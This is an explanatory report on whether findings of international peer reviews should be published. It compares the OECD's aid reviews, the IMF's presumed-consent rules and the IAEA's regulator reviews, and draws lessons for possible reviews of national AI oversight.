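# Publishing or withholding the findings of international peer reviews of national AI oversight

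## What a peer review produces and who decides whether it is published

In an international peer review, experts from other states or from an international body assess one state's laws and institutions against an agreed standard. The ultimate goal, according to Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is to help the reviewed state improve its policies and comply with established standards. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, conducts dozens of these reviews a year. Governments also submit to peer reviews in fields such as nuclear safety and the control of money laundering.

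If states extended international peer review to artificial intelligence, each review would examine a national AI regime, meaning the laws, regulators, testing bodies and procedures by which a state oversees AI developers and their systems. A review team might conclude that the country's AI regulator could not do its job because, for example, it had no power to demand test results from developers or no staff who could interpret them. The responsible ministry would see that finding in any case, but the reviewing body's rules would determine whether it also went to the parliament that sets the regulator's budget, the companies the regulator supervises, or the public. Publishing the finding would give legislators and voters a reason to fix the regulator. It would also show outsiders where oversight is weak, and a government that expects publication may hide the weakness from the reviewers.

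Peer review differs from inspection, in which an inspector checks whether someone has kept a specific obligation, usually with a legal right of access, and a breach can lead to sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does both. Its safeguards inspectors verify that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, while its peer review missions visit nuclear regulators at the host government's invitation and give advice. Peer review differs even more from an audit of an AI company, which examines a developer's controls or models. Peer reviewers would examine the public authority that is supposed to read such audits and act on them. They might well see company files too, so a dispute over publication could involve firms' secrets as well as the state's.

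### From self-assessment to follow-up

Donor countries and the European Union review one another's foreign aid through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC). Aid is a less sensitive subject than AI oversight, but the order of the review steps would need little change. *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023) shows who reads what at each step.

Preparation starts a year ahead, when the secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) agrees a timetable with the reviewed member and the two other members that will act as peers. Each peer sends two officials. The reviewed member supplies documents, a statistical report and a list of partner organisations the team may approach. At least eight weeks before the team visits its headquarters, the member also submits a self-assessment of its strengths and difficulties. The self-assessment is posted on the OECD's restricted network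 and marked "for official use", so it circulates only among officials. In a review of AI oversight, a regulator would use it to admit how few engineers it employs or which laboratories it has never visited.

The team meanwhile asks the member's partners for their own assessment. It then drafts an inception note proposing three to five areas for study and agrees on them with the member. The OECD publishes the chosen areas and the partner countries where the team will consult, but not the note itself. The reviewed state therefore has a say in what the reviewers examine long before the question of publication comes up.

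The team then conducts interviews. It normally spends four or five days at headquarters, where it meets the responsible ministry, other departments, the national audit authority, members of parliament, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It usually spends another three to five days in a country that receives the member's aid. At the end of the headquarters visit, it presents a paper of preliminary findings, or "key impressions". Only the reviewed member receives this paper. It is not an official OECD document, and the methodology bars its publication. It may well be the bluntest text of the process, since the team writes it only for the member and before any negotiation over wording.

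The secretariat then drafts the report, the peers review it, and the member checks the facts. Senior officials of the member discuss the key findings with the review team before the team writes any recommendations. Every member government gets access to the draft three weeks before the committee meets. The committee discusses it for half a day in Paris. A reviewed member that disagrees with a recommendation or wants different wording should say so there, in front of the others, because the OECD holds that only objections that seem legitimate to other members should count. This makes it harder for the member to weaken the report quietly, but it could still do so, because it also attends the editing session straight after the meeting. The committee approves the edited text in writing, with three days for final amendments.

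The OECD then publishes the review on its website, usually to coincide with a launch event in the member's capital and where possible within six to eight weeks of the meeting. The methodology strongly encourages the member to submit a written response within six months of publication, setting out what it intends to do. Two to three years after the meeting, a senior official of the secretariat returns for about a day of talks on what has changed. The member checks the conclusions for factual errors before they go to the committee.

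### Three publication rules and four questions

Reviewing bodies follow one of three rules on publication. Under *presumed publication*, everyone expects the report to appear, but the reviewed state may refuse. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) treats its reports on member economies this way. Under *publication by consent*, the reviewed state decides whether to release the report, and there is no general expectation either way. The IAEA follows this rule. Under *publication by default*, the reviewing body publishes the report once it has adopted it, and the reviewed state has no veto. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, follows this rule.

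Presumed publication and publication by consent differ little formally, since the state can refuse under both. But a presumption makes publishing the norm, so a missing report stands out and invites questions, whereas without that norm outsiders may not even realise that a report exists.

A single review can also combine different publication rules. The DAC publishes the main report by default, but it publishes the member's self-assessment and written response only if the member agrees. It publishes the follow-up review online unless the member specifies otherwise. Calling a body's reviews "public" without naming the document is therefore not very informative.

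Arguments about publication often conflate four questions: who decides, what is published, when, and what happens if the state refuses. A body can be open on one and very restrictive on another.

The decision to publish may rest with the reviewed state, the secretariat or a committee of governments. In the DAC, the committee approves the report, and the reviewed member belongs to the committee. Only adopted reports are published by default, so a state that cannot block publication has a strong reason to contest the text before adoption.

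The published findings can range from a list of ratings to the full report, with or without specified passages redacted. The DAC publishes its complete report, but the public sees only the wording left after the fact check, the committee's discussion and the editing session. The "key impressions" stay with the member and are not published.

Even if the other questions are settled in favour of openness, a long delay can leave the published report of little use. Some bodies restrict a report at first and open it to the public later, which is called derestriction. If derestricting a review of an AI regulator took three years, readers would learn how well the regulator had supervised models that few people still used. A report can also be launched publicly before the public can read it. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* (2025), Egypt's communications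 ministry presented an assessment of the country's AI readiness at an event in Giza when the document was not yet public.

Rules most need to cover what happens when a state refuses publication. The reviewing body might do nothing, announce the refusal, publish its own summary, or treat the refusal as a breach of membership. A DAC member that withholds its self-assessment faces no stated consequence, and the procedure has no separate step at which the member could refuse publication of the main report. If a state can depart from a presumption of publication without consequence, the presumption will probably work much like publication by consent.

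### What exists for AI in December 2026

No binding peer review of national AI safety regimes exists as of December 2026. States have not agreed on a standard for supervising the developers of advanced AI, and no international body has a mandate to test a government's supervision against one. Several international exercises do assess AI policy country by country, and many of their results are public.

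The OECD's country reviews come closest to the definition. Its review of Egypt (OECD, 2024) used gap analysis and comparison with other states to examine how far the country had put the OECD's AI Principles into practice. The review therefore had an agreed, though non-binding, standard and an outside assessor. OECD staff, who are not peers in the strict sense, carried it out under the auspices of two committees and as part of a wider programme of co-operation with Egypt. For Germany, the OECD benchmarked the national AI ecosystem and discussed progress on the government's AI strategy, drawing on interviews from 2023 and partly on a research programme financed by the German federal government. Both reviews are public. One of the Principles covers robustness, security and safety, but the reviews' stated aims are to strengthen the AI ecosystem and steer policy, which is quite different from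 assessing whether a regulator could detect a dangerous model and stop its release.

The OECD's other instruments are further from peer review. For *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), OECD staff surveyed and interviewed policymakers about what EU member states were doing to develop and adopt AI. An OECD index (2026) measures national AI capabilities and progress on the same Principles. Governments assess themselves with the questionnaire in the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. The most unflattering published figures on safeguards describe how governments handle their own AI systems, not how they supervise developers. The OECD found that only 14 of 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 of 36 conduct audits afterwards.

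UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses the Readiness Assessment Methodology to show countries how prepared they are to apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO spent a year on Chile's assessment with the Chilean government and a consultancy, published the result, and described it as part of work with more than fifty countries. India's technology ministry and UNESCO jointly presented India's assessment at a summit in New Delhi (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

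The UNESCO reports do contain criticism. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, notes in its summary that the country had no finished AI strategy and that its institutions were somewhat fragmented. These findings concern governance, but they are mild enough for a government to present at a public launch. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) runs a similar exercise in response to government demand. It had completed 26 national assessments when it published a synthesis of them, *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). Since governments request this work or help to produce it, the reports seem in effect to be published by consent, whatever the formal rule. Their publication is therefore weak evidence of how a state would behave if reviewers told it that its AI regulator was failing.

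A treaty could in time bring something more demanding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 26 requires each Party to have independent oversight bodies with adequate powers, expertise and resources. Article 24 requires each Party to report on its own implementation to a conference of the other Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. No team visits the country, and any recommendations from the conference are not legally binding, according to the Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty.

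The convention also leaves out much that safety reviewers would want to see. It does not cover national defence, Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption would cover much of what a leading laboratory does before releasing a system.

No reports under the convention are due yet because it cannot enter into force before February 2027. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then more than three months must pass. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures by September 2026, but in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the European Union.

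It is still undecided whether the reports will be public. Article 24 contains no rule on publication and leaves the format and process to the conference, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The Council of Europe defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, so a single government that kept objecting could block a rule that reports be published by default.

Most of the technical expertise for judging AI safety is elsewhere, in the network of government institutes that test advanced models. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The founding *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes committed them to co-operate on research, testing and guidance. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation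 and Science, a change the UK government presented as reflecting a focus on the science of evaluation.

The network chooses which of its results to publish. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. The network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises third-party evaluators on running automated tests of models. The members assess AI systems, not one another's regulators or laws.

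They have at least begun to discuss disclosure. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute argued evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as test data on biological or cyber weapons and working techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. That advice is for people who test models. Reviewers of a government would also have to decide how to handle a finding that its regulator had missed something.

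## The IMF: publication is voluntary but presumed

IMF economists routinely write unwelcome findings about governments and bank supervisors. Any member can refuse to let the IMF publish a report on its economy. Yet by the middle of 2024, the IMF had published 207 of the 211 main country reports that its board discussed in 2023. It also announces refusals, so outsiders can see which governments withheld their reports.

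Most of these reports come from Article IV consultations, named after an article of the IMF's founding treaty. Usually once a year, a staff team visits the country, questions the finance ministry, the central bank and others, and writes a report on the economy and the government's policies. The report goes to the Executive Board, whose directors represent all the member governments. The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) examines a country's financial system in more depth, including how well the authorities supervise it. The FSAP is the closer model of the two for a review of AI regulators, because its assessors compare supervisors with international standards. IMF staff are not strictly peers, but representatives of other governments discuss their reports.

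An FSAP produces several documents, and the expectation of publication is weakest for the most detailed ones. According to the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), the main report to the Board is presumed to be published, as an Article IV report is, but the IMF releases the detailed assessments of how far supervisors meet each standard only if both the member and IMF management agree. Staff must also keep confidential information about individual banks out of every public document.

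### From draft to release

IMF staff may not negotiate a report with the government or show it the draft, whereas in the OECD's aid reviews the reviewed member checks the draft and attends the editing session. However, IMF staff are expected to show the government the passages that describe its views, and they may share many FSAP documents, including the detailed assessments. They must also have raised every major issue with the government beforehand, so a finance ministry should know the criticisms before the Board does.

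Under the IMF's current rules, set out in the *2025 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy*, a member's consent to publication is "voluntary but presumed", which means the IMF normally treats silence as consent. A member that wants to stop or delay publication must act before the Board meeting ends. It can object, ask for more time, or agree on condition that the IMF accepts certain deletions. If it does none of these, the IMF publishes the report, normally within 14 days.

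A member that asked for time or for deletions has 14 days after the meeting to decide on publication, and it can then extend the period to 28 days. If it has not objected by the deadline, the IMF presumes its consent and publishes after settling any outstanding requests for changes. A member that has objected can still consent at any later date.

Governments can also opt out of this procedure. The IMF then needs their explicit consent to publish each document, so a report stays unpublished if the government doesn't respond. As of March 2026, 27 members had opted out, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

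Even these members cannot hide that a report exists. When a member refuses, the IMF posts a dated notice on its web page for that country, stating that the Board has considered the matter and the member has not consented to publication. If a member that has opted out never answers, the notice states that it has not made a decision. Staff can post the notice without the government's permission or comments, and it stays up until the report is published. The notice gives no reason for the refusal, so readers may suspect the worst, which gives a government with a fairly good report some reason to publish it.

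The IMF normally issues a press release summarising the Board's assessment within two business days of an Article IV discussion. The press release must state whether the member intends to publish the full staff report. It also needs the member's consent, which the member again usually gives by not objecting. A government can release the press release and withhold the staff report, but not the reverse. If it agrees to publish both, it may ask for up to seven days so that they appear together.

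The published package contains the staff report, the press release and usually a statement by the director who represents the country. The government may add a reply. If a report appears more than 90 days after the meeting, the IMF posts it online but leaves it off the list of new publications, so that readers don't mistake it for fresh analysis. The IMF also opens series of Board documents in its archives after three, five or twenty years, so a refusal to publish may only delay a report's release.

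### What a government can have removed

A member may ask the IMF to delete two kinds of text. One is "highly market-sensitive material", mainly about exchange rates, interest rates, the financial sector or the government's ability to pay its debts. The material must be unknown to the public, relevant to markets in the near term and specific enough to create "a clear risk of triggering a disruptive market reaction if disclosed". The other is unpublished operational detail about a policy the government intends to carry out, if early disclosure would in itself "seriously undermine the ability of the member to implement those policy intentions".

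Embarrassment alone does not justify a deletion. Under the rules, "politically sensitive material shall not be deleted" unless it also meets one of these two tests. The IMF explained in its *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) that judgements about political sensitivity would be highly subjective and would invite governments to negotiate the text.

In practice, staff apply the market test narrowly and do not normally regard their own views, projections and recommendations as specific enough to qualify for deletion. The date on which a government planned to close a failing bank could probably be deleted, while a finding that the bank supervisor had too few inspectors would probably stay. By the same logic, a finding that an AI regulator employed nobody who could interpret developers' test results would stay, even if it embarrassed the minister. But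 the IMF wrote the test for financial markets, and it does not allow a passage to be deleted because it would help a criminal or a hostile state.

Deletions change only the public version. The Board discusses the full text, and staff send directors marked-up pages with a justification for each cut, so directors from other governments can see what the member wanted to keep from the public. The IMF's strategy department approves or rejects the requested deletions. A member that disagrees can appeal to the Managing Director, the head of the IMF, and then to the Board. If the cuts would leave a document that undermined the IMF's credibility, the Managing Director must recommend that the Board not publish it. This stops a government from taking credit for openness when the published report omits the main findings.

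Members can also request corrections, which change both the published report and the Board's version. The IMF allows them for typographical errors, factual mistakes, ambiguous wording and misstatements of the government's views. Staff may not use a correction to make a report easier to publish.

IMF management can also approve the removal of information that a government supplied in confidence, even if it meets neither deletion test. The information must not already be public, and the government must be able to substantiate that it gave it in confidence. When this has been unclear, the IMF has given the member the benefit of the doubt. Staff can also tell the Board confidential facts orally or through a secure platform, so that they never enter the report. Members do not have to supply information so detailed that it would disclose the affairs of individual people or companies. These arrangements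 probably help staff learn more, but they also mean that a count of deletions understates how much the public cannot see.

Since 2022 the IMF has automatically removed certain results of its debt-risk model from the public versions of reports on countries that borrow on financial markets. Staff remove these results whether they are good or bad, so readers can't infer anything about a particular country from the omission.

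Deletions requested by governments are fairly rare. In a background paper for the 2024 review, the IMF found them in about 12% of country reports between 2014 and 2022, excluding two years disrupted by the pandemic. The share was about 21% in the years before 2013, after the 2008 financial crisis had made statements about banks more sensitive.

*Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) gives a share of about 15% for 2023, but this appears to be an error. It puts advanced economies at 2% and all other countries at 13%, and an overall share cannot be higher than both of its parts. The figures make sense as counts, which would mean 15 reports out of 207, or about 7%. Excluding automatic cuts, staff reviewed 137 deletion requests that year and approved three quarters of them.

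Corrections are far more common. Members and staff requested about 2,000 in 2023, and the strategy department approved 83%. Of the reports on advanced economies, 97% carried at least one correction, compared with 57% of the others. The department classified about half of the rejected requests as attempts to improve the presentation, and only 2% as attempts to alter the staff's assessment. This suggests that few governments try to overturn a finding through corrections. But the figures exclude requests that never reached the department, and roughly three in ten heads of country teams told the IMF they screen out requests they consider ineligible.

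### How consent came to be presumed

The IMF has had a transparency policy since the 1990s and has strengthened the expectation of publication in stages. Some early changes also widened what members could remove from reports. After a 2003 review, the IMF clarified that material on banking, public finances and a country's vulnerability could count as market-sensitive, as could material on exchange and interest rates (IMF 2003). The same changes allowed the Managing Director to recommend against publishing a report if deletions had undermined it.

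A 2009 review introduced the principle that the IMF discloses documents unless "strong and specific reasons argue against such disclosure". It extended the "voluntary but presumed" rule to the main FSAP reports and allowed the IMF to treat silence as consent. In 2013 the IMF defined prompt publication as within 14 days, began issuing brief public statements when publication was late, and tied publication more firmly to its lending.

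Allowing staff to treat a government's silence as consent had less effect than it could have. The IMF found in 2024 that staff usually still asked for explicit consent, and the policy set no deadline for a reply once they had asked. A government could therefore avoid both publishing and refusing by delaying its answer.

The 2024 review, the most recent, tried to close this gap. It introduced the 14- and 28-day deadlines after which silence counts as consent. It also separated the press release from the staff report, because each had tended to be held until the other was ready. Between 2019 and 2022, Article IV press releases came out an average of ten days after the Board meeting. A press release issued on its own must now disclose whether the member will publish the report. Some directors objected that this was inconsistent with voluntary publication. The review kept the right to opt out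 of consent by silence, which a few directors had wanted to abolish and a few others had insisted on keeping.

The Board also added the independence and candor of staff analysis to the policy's stated aims. It barred changes to published reports except in narrow circumstances, and it widened the appeal procedure to cover every kind of requested change. If an Article IV report omits the government's view on a main issue, the government can now have it added, with a suggested length of 30 to 40 words per topic. The addition must reach the Board at least two business days before the meeting, so directors can weigh the government's answer alongside the criticism.

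### Who publishes and who refuses

Publication rates rose and delays fell after the reforms of 2009 and 2013. In the table, the figures up to 2022 come from the IMF's background paper and those for 2023 from Mandel and colleagues. Delay is the time from the Board's discussion to publication.

| | 2009–12 | 2014–22 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Board documents covered by the policy | 89% | 95% | 95% |
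| Article IV reports | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Reports on IMF lending | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Main FSAP reports | 73% | 86% | 90% |
| Average delay for country reports | 33 days | 16 days | 14 days |

The FSAP reports matter most here because they are the ones that examine supervisors. In each period in the table, the IMF published a smaller share of them than of Article IV reports. But the Board discusses few FSAP reports each year, so the share varies a lot. The IMF published all four that the Board discussed in 2021. In 2023 the Board discussed only ten, so a single refusal lowered the share by ten percentage points.

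In 2023 every advanced economy published all its country reports. Mandel and colleagues list five members that did not publish all their Article IV, combined or FSAP reports: Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe. Between 2014 and 2022, members withheld 65 of 1,628 country reports, and 11 countries accounted for 41 of those withheld. Bahrain withheld the most, followed by Turkmenistan, Oman, Brunei, and Antigua and Barbuda.

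The IMF checked what changes governments had requested before they withheld the 65 reports. They had requested none for about half of the reports, and the IMF had approved every request for another quarter. It had rejected a deletion in only three cases. Fear of market panic therefore does not seem to explain many of the refusals. If governments had mainly wanted to protect sensitive details, more would presumably have asked to delete them first. The IMF attributes the refusals to country-specific factors. Some governments may object to the overall verdict, which no deletion could fix, but the figures cannot show this.

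Long delays also tend to come from the same governments. From 2014 to 2022, about 12% of published country reports appeared more than 28 days after the Board meeting, and seven countries accounted for almost a quarter of these. In 2023, Türkiye's report took 212 days and St. Lucia's took 196. Both count as published because the IMF's statistics include everything released by the end of June of the following year. The 2024 deadlines target such delays, but the 2023 figures predate them and so can't show whether they work.

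The publication rate also counts only reports that reached the Board, so it leaves out reviews that never took place. A government that wants to avoid publication can delay the consultation. The IMF responds by publishing a list of members whose Article IV consultations are more than 18 months late. The most recent list shows the position at the end of 2025 (IMF, 2026). A delay does not prove that a government is hiding anything, and the papers that staff prepare for the Board's informal briefings on these cases are not presumed to be published.

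It is hard to say how much of the rise in publication the presumption caused. Rates rose after the rules changed, but the IMF changed several rules at once, and no group of members stayed under the old ones for comparison. Still, publication rates are very high under the presumption even though members can refuse, and the holdouts are few enough for the IMF to name.

### Loans and the 70% vote

The IMF has more leverage over members that want to borrow. Publication is still formally voluntary, but the Managing Director will generally not recommend that the Board approve a loan, or complete a review of an existing one, unless the member has explicitly consented to publication of the staff report. If a member consents, receives the Board's approval and then withdraws its consent, the Managing Director will generally not support its next request.

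This condition once applied only to exceptionally large loans and to the Flexible Credit Line, a facility for countries with strong policies. The 2013 review extended it to all IMF lending. The share of lending reports that were published then rose from an average of 96% in 2009–12 to 99% in 2014–22. The condition may not have caused even this small rise, because the publication rate for Article IV reports, to which it did not apply, rose by five percentage points over the same period. Still, all 81 separate lending reports that the Board considered in 2023 were public by mid-2024, and refusals occurred only among the other reports. A body that reviewed AI regulators could use the same method only if it controlled something that governments wanted as much as credit.

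The IMF can also publish its report to a member against that member's will. Article XII, Section 8 of its founding treaty allows this if members holding 70% of the total voting power agree. Votes depend mainly on members' financial contributions, so large economies have the most. The report must concern economic conditions that "directly tend to produce a serious disequilibrium" in members' international balance of payments, so a report that is merely unflattering would not qualify.

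The IMF has never tried to use this power, according to an IMF background paper on the legal framework. Governments may behave better because the power exists, but there is little evidence either way, since nobody has invoked it in public. The provision matters more in ordinary cases, because the IMF interprets it as forbidding publication of the Board's views on a member without that member's consent in all other circumstances. The consent requirement therefore comes from the treaty as well as Board policy, so the Board could not easily switch to publication by default. A new review body for AI would not start with this constraint unless states wrote it into the founding agreement.

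The IMF does publicise one kind of misconduct whether or not the member agrees. If the Board finds that a government breached its obligations by supplying false information, the IMF generally has to make the relevant facts public, except in minor cases. This penalises dishonesty, so a government that dislikes what an honest report would reveal still takes a risk if it misleads the reviewers.

### What publication does to candor

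The IMF describes a conflict between two of its roles. It needs governments to speak openly to it as a trusted adviser, which they may not do if they expect their words to be published. But as a watchdog over the world economy, it also needs to publish criticism that readers believe is independent. Under its guidance, a government's publication plans should not affect how candid or complete a staff report is. It is difficult to measure whether staff manage this.

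For the 2024 review, the IMF began a survey in mid-2023. It received answers from 21 of 24 executive directors, 74 of 190 national authorities and 109 of 148 mission chiefs, the staff members who lead the country teams. Most respondents were satisfied, and 80% of mission chiefs and 99% of national authorities thought that the policy adequately protected the candor and independence of staff analysis. About three quarters of mission chiefs reported no pressure from directors or governments to soften their messages.

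When asked more specific questions, however, almost half of mission chiefs (48%) acknowledged that the sensitivity of an issue could limit how candid a report was, and 47% said the same of the need to stay on good terms with the government. Of the national authorities, 48% thought that concern over politically sensitive messages might have led to less candid or watered-down reports. The reports criticise these authorities' own governments, so the authorities had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Some civil society organisations also thought that the IMF wrote more candidly about some groups of countries than about others.

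Yet none of this isolates the effect of publication. Staff would have reason to soften even a confidential report, because the finance ministry reads it and the team has to work with that ministry again the following year. The surveys did not compare published reports with unpublished ones, or reports written before and after a change in the rules, and three fifths of the national authorities did not reply.

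The most direct evidence on publication comes from the executive directors. Of those who responded, 37% thought that a government's refusal to consent could create pressure to water down the text. If they are right, the veto weakens reports by giving staff who want their work published a reason to write something the government will accept. But 37% of this group is at most eight people, and they represent the governments that hold the veto.

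Respondents can also be wrong about how the process works. In the same survey, 54% of national authorities blamed late publication on discussions about corrections and deletions. But according to IMF records for 2018 to 2022, only 11% of the reports published more than 28 days after the Board meeting still had unsettled requests for such changes after 28 days. Most of the others seem to have been waiting for the government's consent.

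## The IAEA: publication with the host state's consent

The IAEA reviews a country's nuclear regulator only if the government invites it, whereas IMF members have to receive the economists who review them. A state that hosts an IAEA review is called the host. By not inviting a review, a state can avoid criticism before the question of publication arises.

The agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the laws, staff and procedures a state uses to oversee nuclear and radiation safety. It is the closest existing model for a review of an AI regulator because the reviewers are mostly regulators from other countries and they assess the public authority, not the plants it supervises. The IAEA counts 149 IRRS missions between 2006 and 2024.

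Two other IAEA services follow the same pattern of invitation, visit and report. Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) examine how safely a nuclear power plant operates. The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) examines how well a state guards nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage.

The phrase "publication by consent" exactly describes only IPPAS reports, which stay secret unless the host state releases them. IRRS and OSART reports become public unless the host state objects, which in practice is closer to the IMF's presumption of publication.

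### How the IAEA reviews a regulator

A government usually asks for an IRRS mission two or three years in advance. A full review covers ten subjects, from the state's legislation to the regulator's inspections, enforcement and emergency planning. The host can ask to leave out particular agencies, facilities or activities if it justifies the request, and it chooses whether to include the overlap between safety and security. It can therefore keep an awkward subject out of the review before the review begins. A government that invited reviewers to examine its AI oversight might, for example, exclude the body that tests whether models are useful for making weapons.

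The regulator then assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Its staff answer questionnaires based on the IAEA's safety standards, attach documents as evidence, and draw up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found. The reviewers receive all this two months before they arrive.

The team normally has 12 to 21 members, led by a senior regulator from another country, and stays for 9 to 15 days. The IAEA selects the members in consultation with the host state, whose nationals cannot serve on the team. The reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch the regulator's staff at work, including on visits to the facilities the staff supervise. This lets the reviewers compare what the regulator wrote about its inspections with an actual inspection.

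The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013) define the findings a review team may make. The team issues a *recommendation* when something the safety requirements call for is missing, incomplete or badly implemented. A *suggestion* covers an improvement the requirements do not strictly demand, and a *good practice* is something other regulators could copy. Each recommendation must cite the requirement behind it and specify who should act, which makes it harder for a host to dismiss criticism as the reviewers' opinion. Reviewers of AI regulators could not cite requirements in this way until states agreed on a standard.

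The host reads a preliminary report before the team leaves and can discuss it with the reviewers. It may later send written comments, but only on factual accuracy, and the IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving them. Findings do not usually change at this stage, so a host that wants gentler wording would probably ask for it during the mission, in conversations with no public record.

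Two to four years after a review, the host can invite a team back to check on progress. The follow-up missions of 2018 to 2022 covered 669 recommendations and suggestions, and the reviewers closed just under 85% of them. The rate for individual states ranged from 50% to 98%, but the IAEA does not identify the state with the lowest rate. These rates can overstate how much work is finished, because reviewers may close an item when they are confident that the host will complete it.

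### Ninety days to object

At first, only the host's liaison officer, the review team and the relevant IAEA staff receive the final IRRS report. The host may share it with anyone. Under the 2013 guidelines, the IAEA publishes the report 90 days after sending it to the host, unless the host "specifically requests that it remains restricted", so a government that does nothing in effect consents to publication.

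The rule for plant reviews is almost the same. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the report is at first restricted to the agency, the plant's owner and the national regulator. The restriction lapses after 90 days unless the host country requests otherwise. Many hosts and plants also post their reports themselves.

The IAEA replaced the 2013 guidelines with its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018). On its current web page about the service, the IAEA says only that countries are "encouraged" to publish, and gives no deadline. The 90-day rule probably still applies to reviews of regulators, since the IAEA describes it as current practice for reviews of plants. If it no longer applies, the encouragement alone would be a weaker commitment.

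The IAEA's rule differs from the IMF's mainly in placing few requirements on a government that refuses publication. The 2013 guidelines do not require the host to give a reason, and they do not provide for a public notice of the refusal. They also contain no test for what a host may delete, such as the IMF's test for market-sensitive material. The 90 days are also much longer than the IMF's 14. A regulator can use the time to start fixing problems or prepare a reply, so that it has something to announce when the criticism appears.

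### The attempt to change the rules after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, responded by proposing changes that would have taken some control away from host states. Countries with nuclear power would agree to regular reviews of their plants, emergency planning and regulators (IAEA, 2011). The agency might pick plants at random and review one in ten worldwide over, say, three years. The reports would go to all member states, so hosts could no longer choose which governments read them, though they might still have controlled whether the public could.

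Member states removed most of this within months. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compared successive drafts of the agency's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. One draft committed countries to "periodically invite peer reviews", and the next only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily. The target of one plant in ten and the idea of random selection had already been dropped. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the primary role of national authorities, while France wanted stricter international action.

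Canada's representative complained to the IAEA's board that the draft plan offered "little in the way of increased transparency", as Industrial Info Resources reported. In the plan they adopted that September, states told the agency's secretariat to publish peer review results promptly, but only with the consent of the state concerned. They also asked the secretariat to say where and when reviews had taken place, which at least lets outsiders know that a report should exist.

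The plan did have some effect on openness. The IAEA later shared the results of reviews from the previous decade, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's post-Fukushima progress report*. But states kept control of what reviewers could see, so they could keep material out of a report without having to redact it. In its own progress report, the UK government (2013) promised to provide information for peer review "subject to security and commercial considerations".

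The states that resisted were mostly defending their right to refuse a review, and publication was a smaller part of the dispute. They would not give up that right even after a disaster forced some 80,000 people from their homes. States with large AI industries would probably put up similar resistance to compulsory reviews of AI regulators with reports open to every government.

In 2007, IAEA reviewers publicly advised Japan to clarify the roles of its nuclear safety bodies. Japan had not done so by 2011, so publication would not have been enough to prevent the accident either.

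### How many reports are public

The IAEA's page on the IRRS links to the public reports but does not give the share of missions they represent. Its online *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* offers a partial check, as it lists each mission and links to the report where one is available. The table counts the entries on a handful of the calendar's pages, which cover scattered months from 2012 onwards. Within each row, it counts each IRRS host, and each site or company that had an OSART review, only once.

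| Service | What it reviews | Rule on release | Entries with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRRS | Nuclear regulators | Public after 90 days unless the host objects | 15 of 15 |
| OSART, first missions | Nuclear power plants | Public after 90 days unless the host objects | 5 of 5 |
| OSART, follow-ups | Nuclear power plants | Public after 90 days unless the host objects | 0 of 5 |
| IPPAS | Protection against theft and sabotage | Secret unless the host releases it | 0 of 5 |

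The IRRS hosts with public reports include Russia, Jordan, Botswana and Armenia as well as wealthy democracies. None of these pages shows an IRRS report that a host has withheld. If hosts withheld one report in five, all 15 reports in a random sample would be public only about 4% of the time. These pages are not a random sample, but they suggest that few hosts object.

The missing reports on follow-up visits to plants are harder to interpret. India's 2012 review of the Rajasthan plant has a report in the calendar, but the IAEA lists the 2014 follow-up without one. The same is true of follow-ups in France, Russia and the Netherlands. Perhaps hosts care less about publicising a second visit, or perhaps the agency is less thorough about posting the results. An empty entry does not prove that a government refused publication, since the IAEA also has no download for Australia's 2017 security follow-up,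 which Australia itself published. Unlike the IMF's website, the calendar usually gives readers no way to tell a refusal from an omission.

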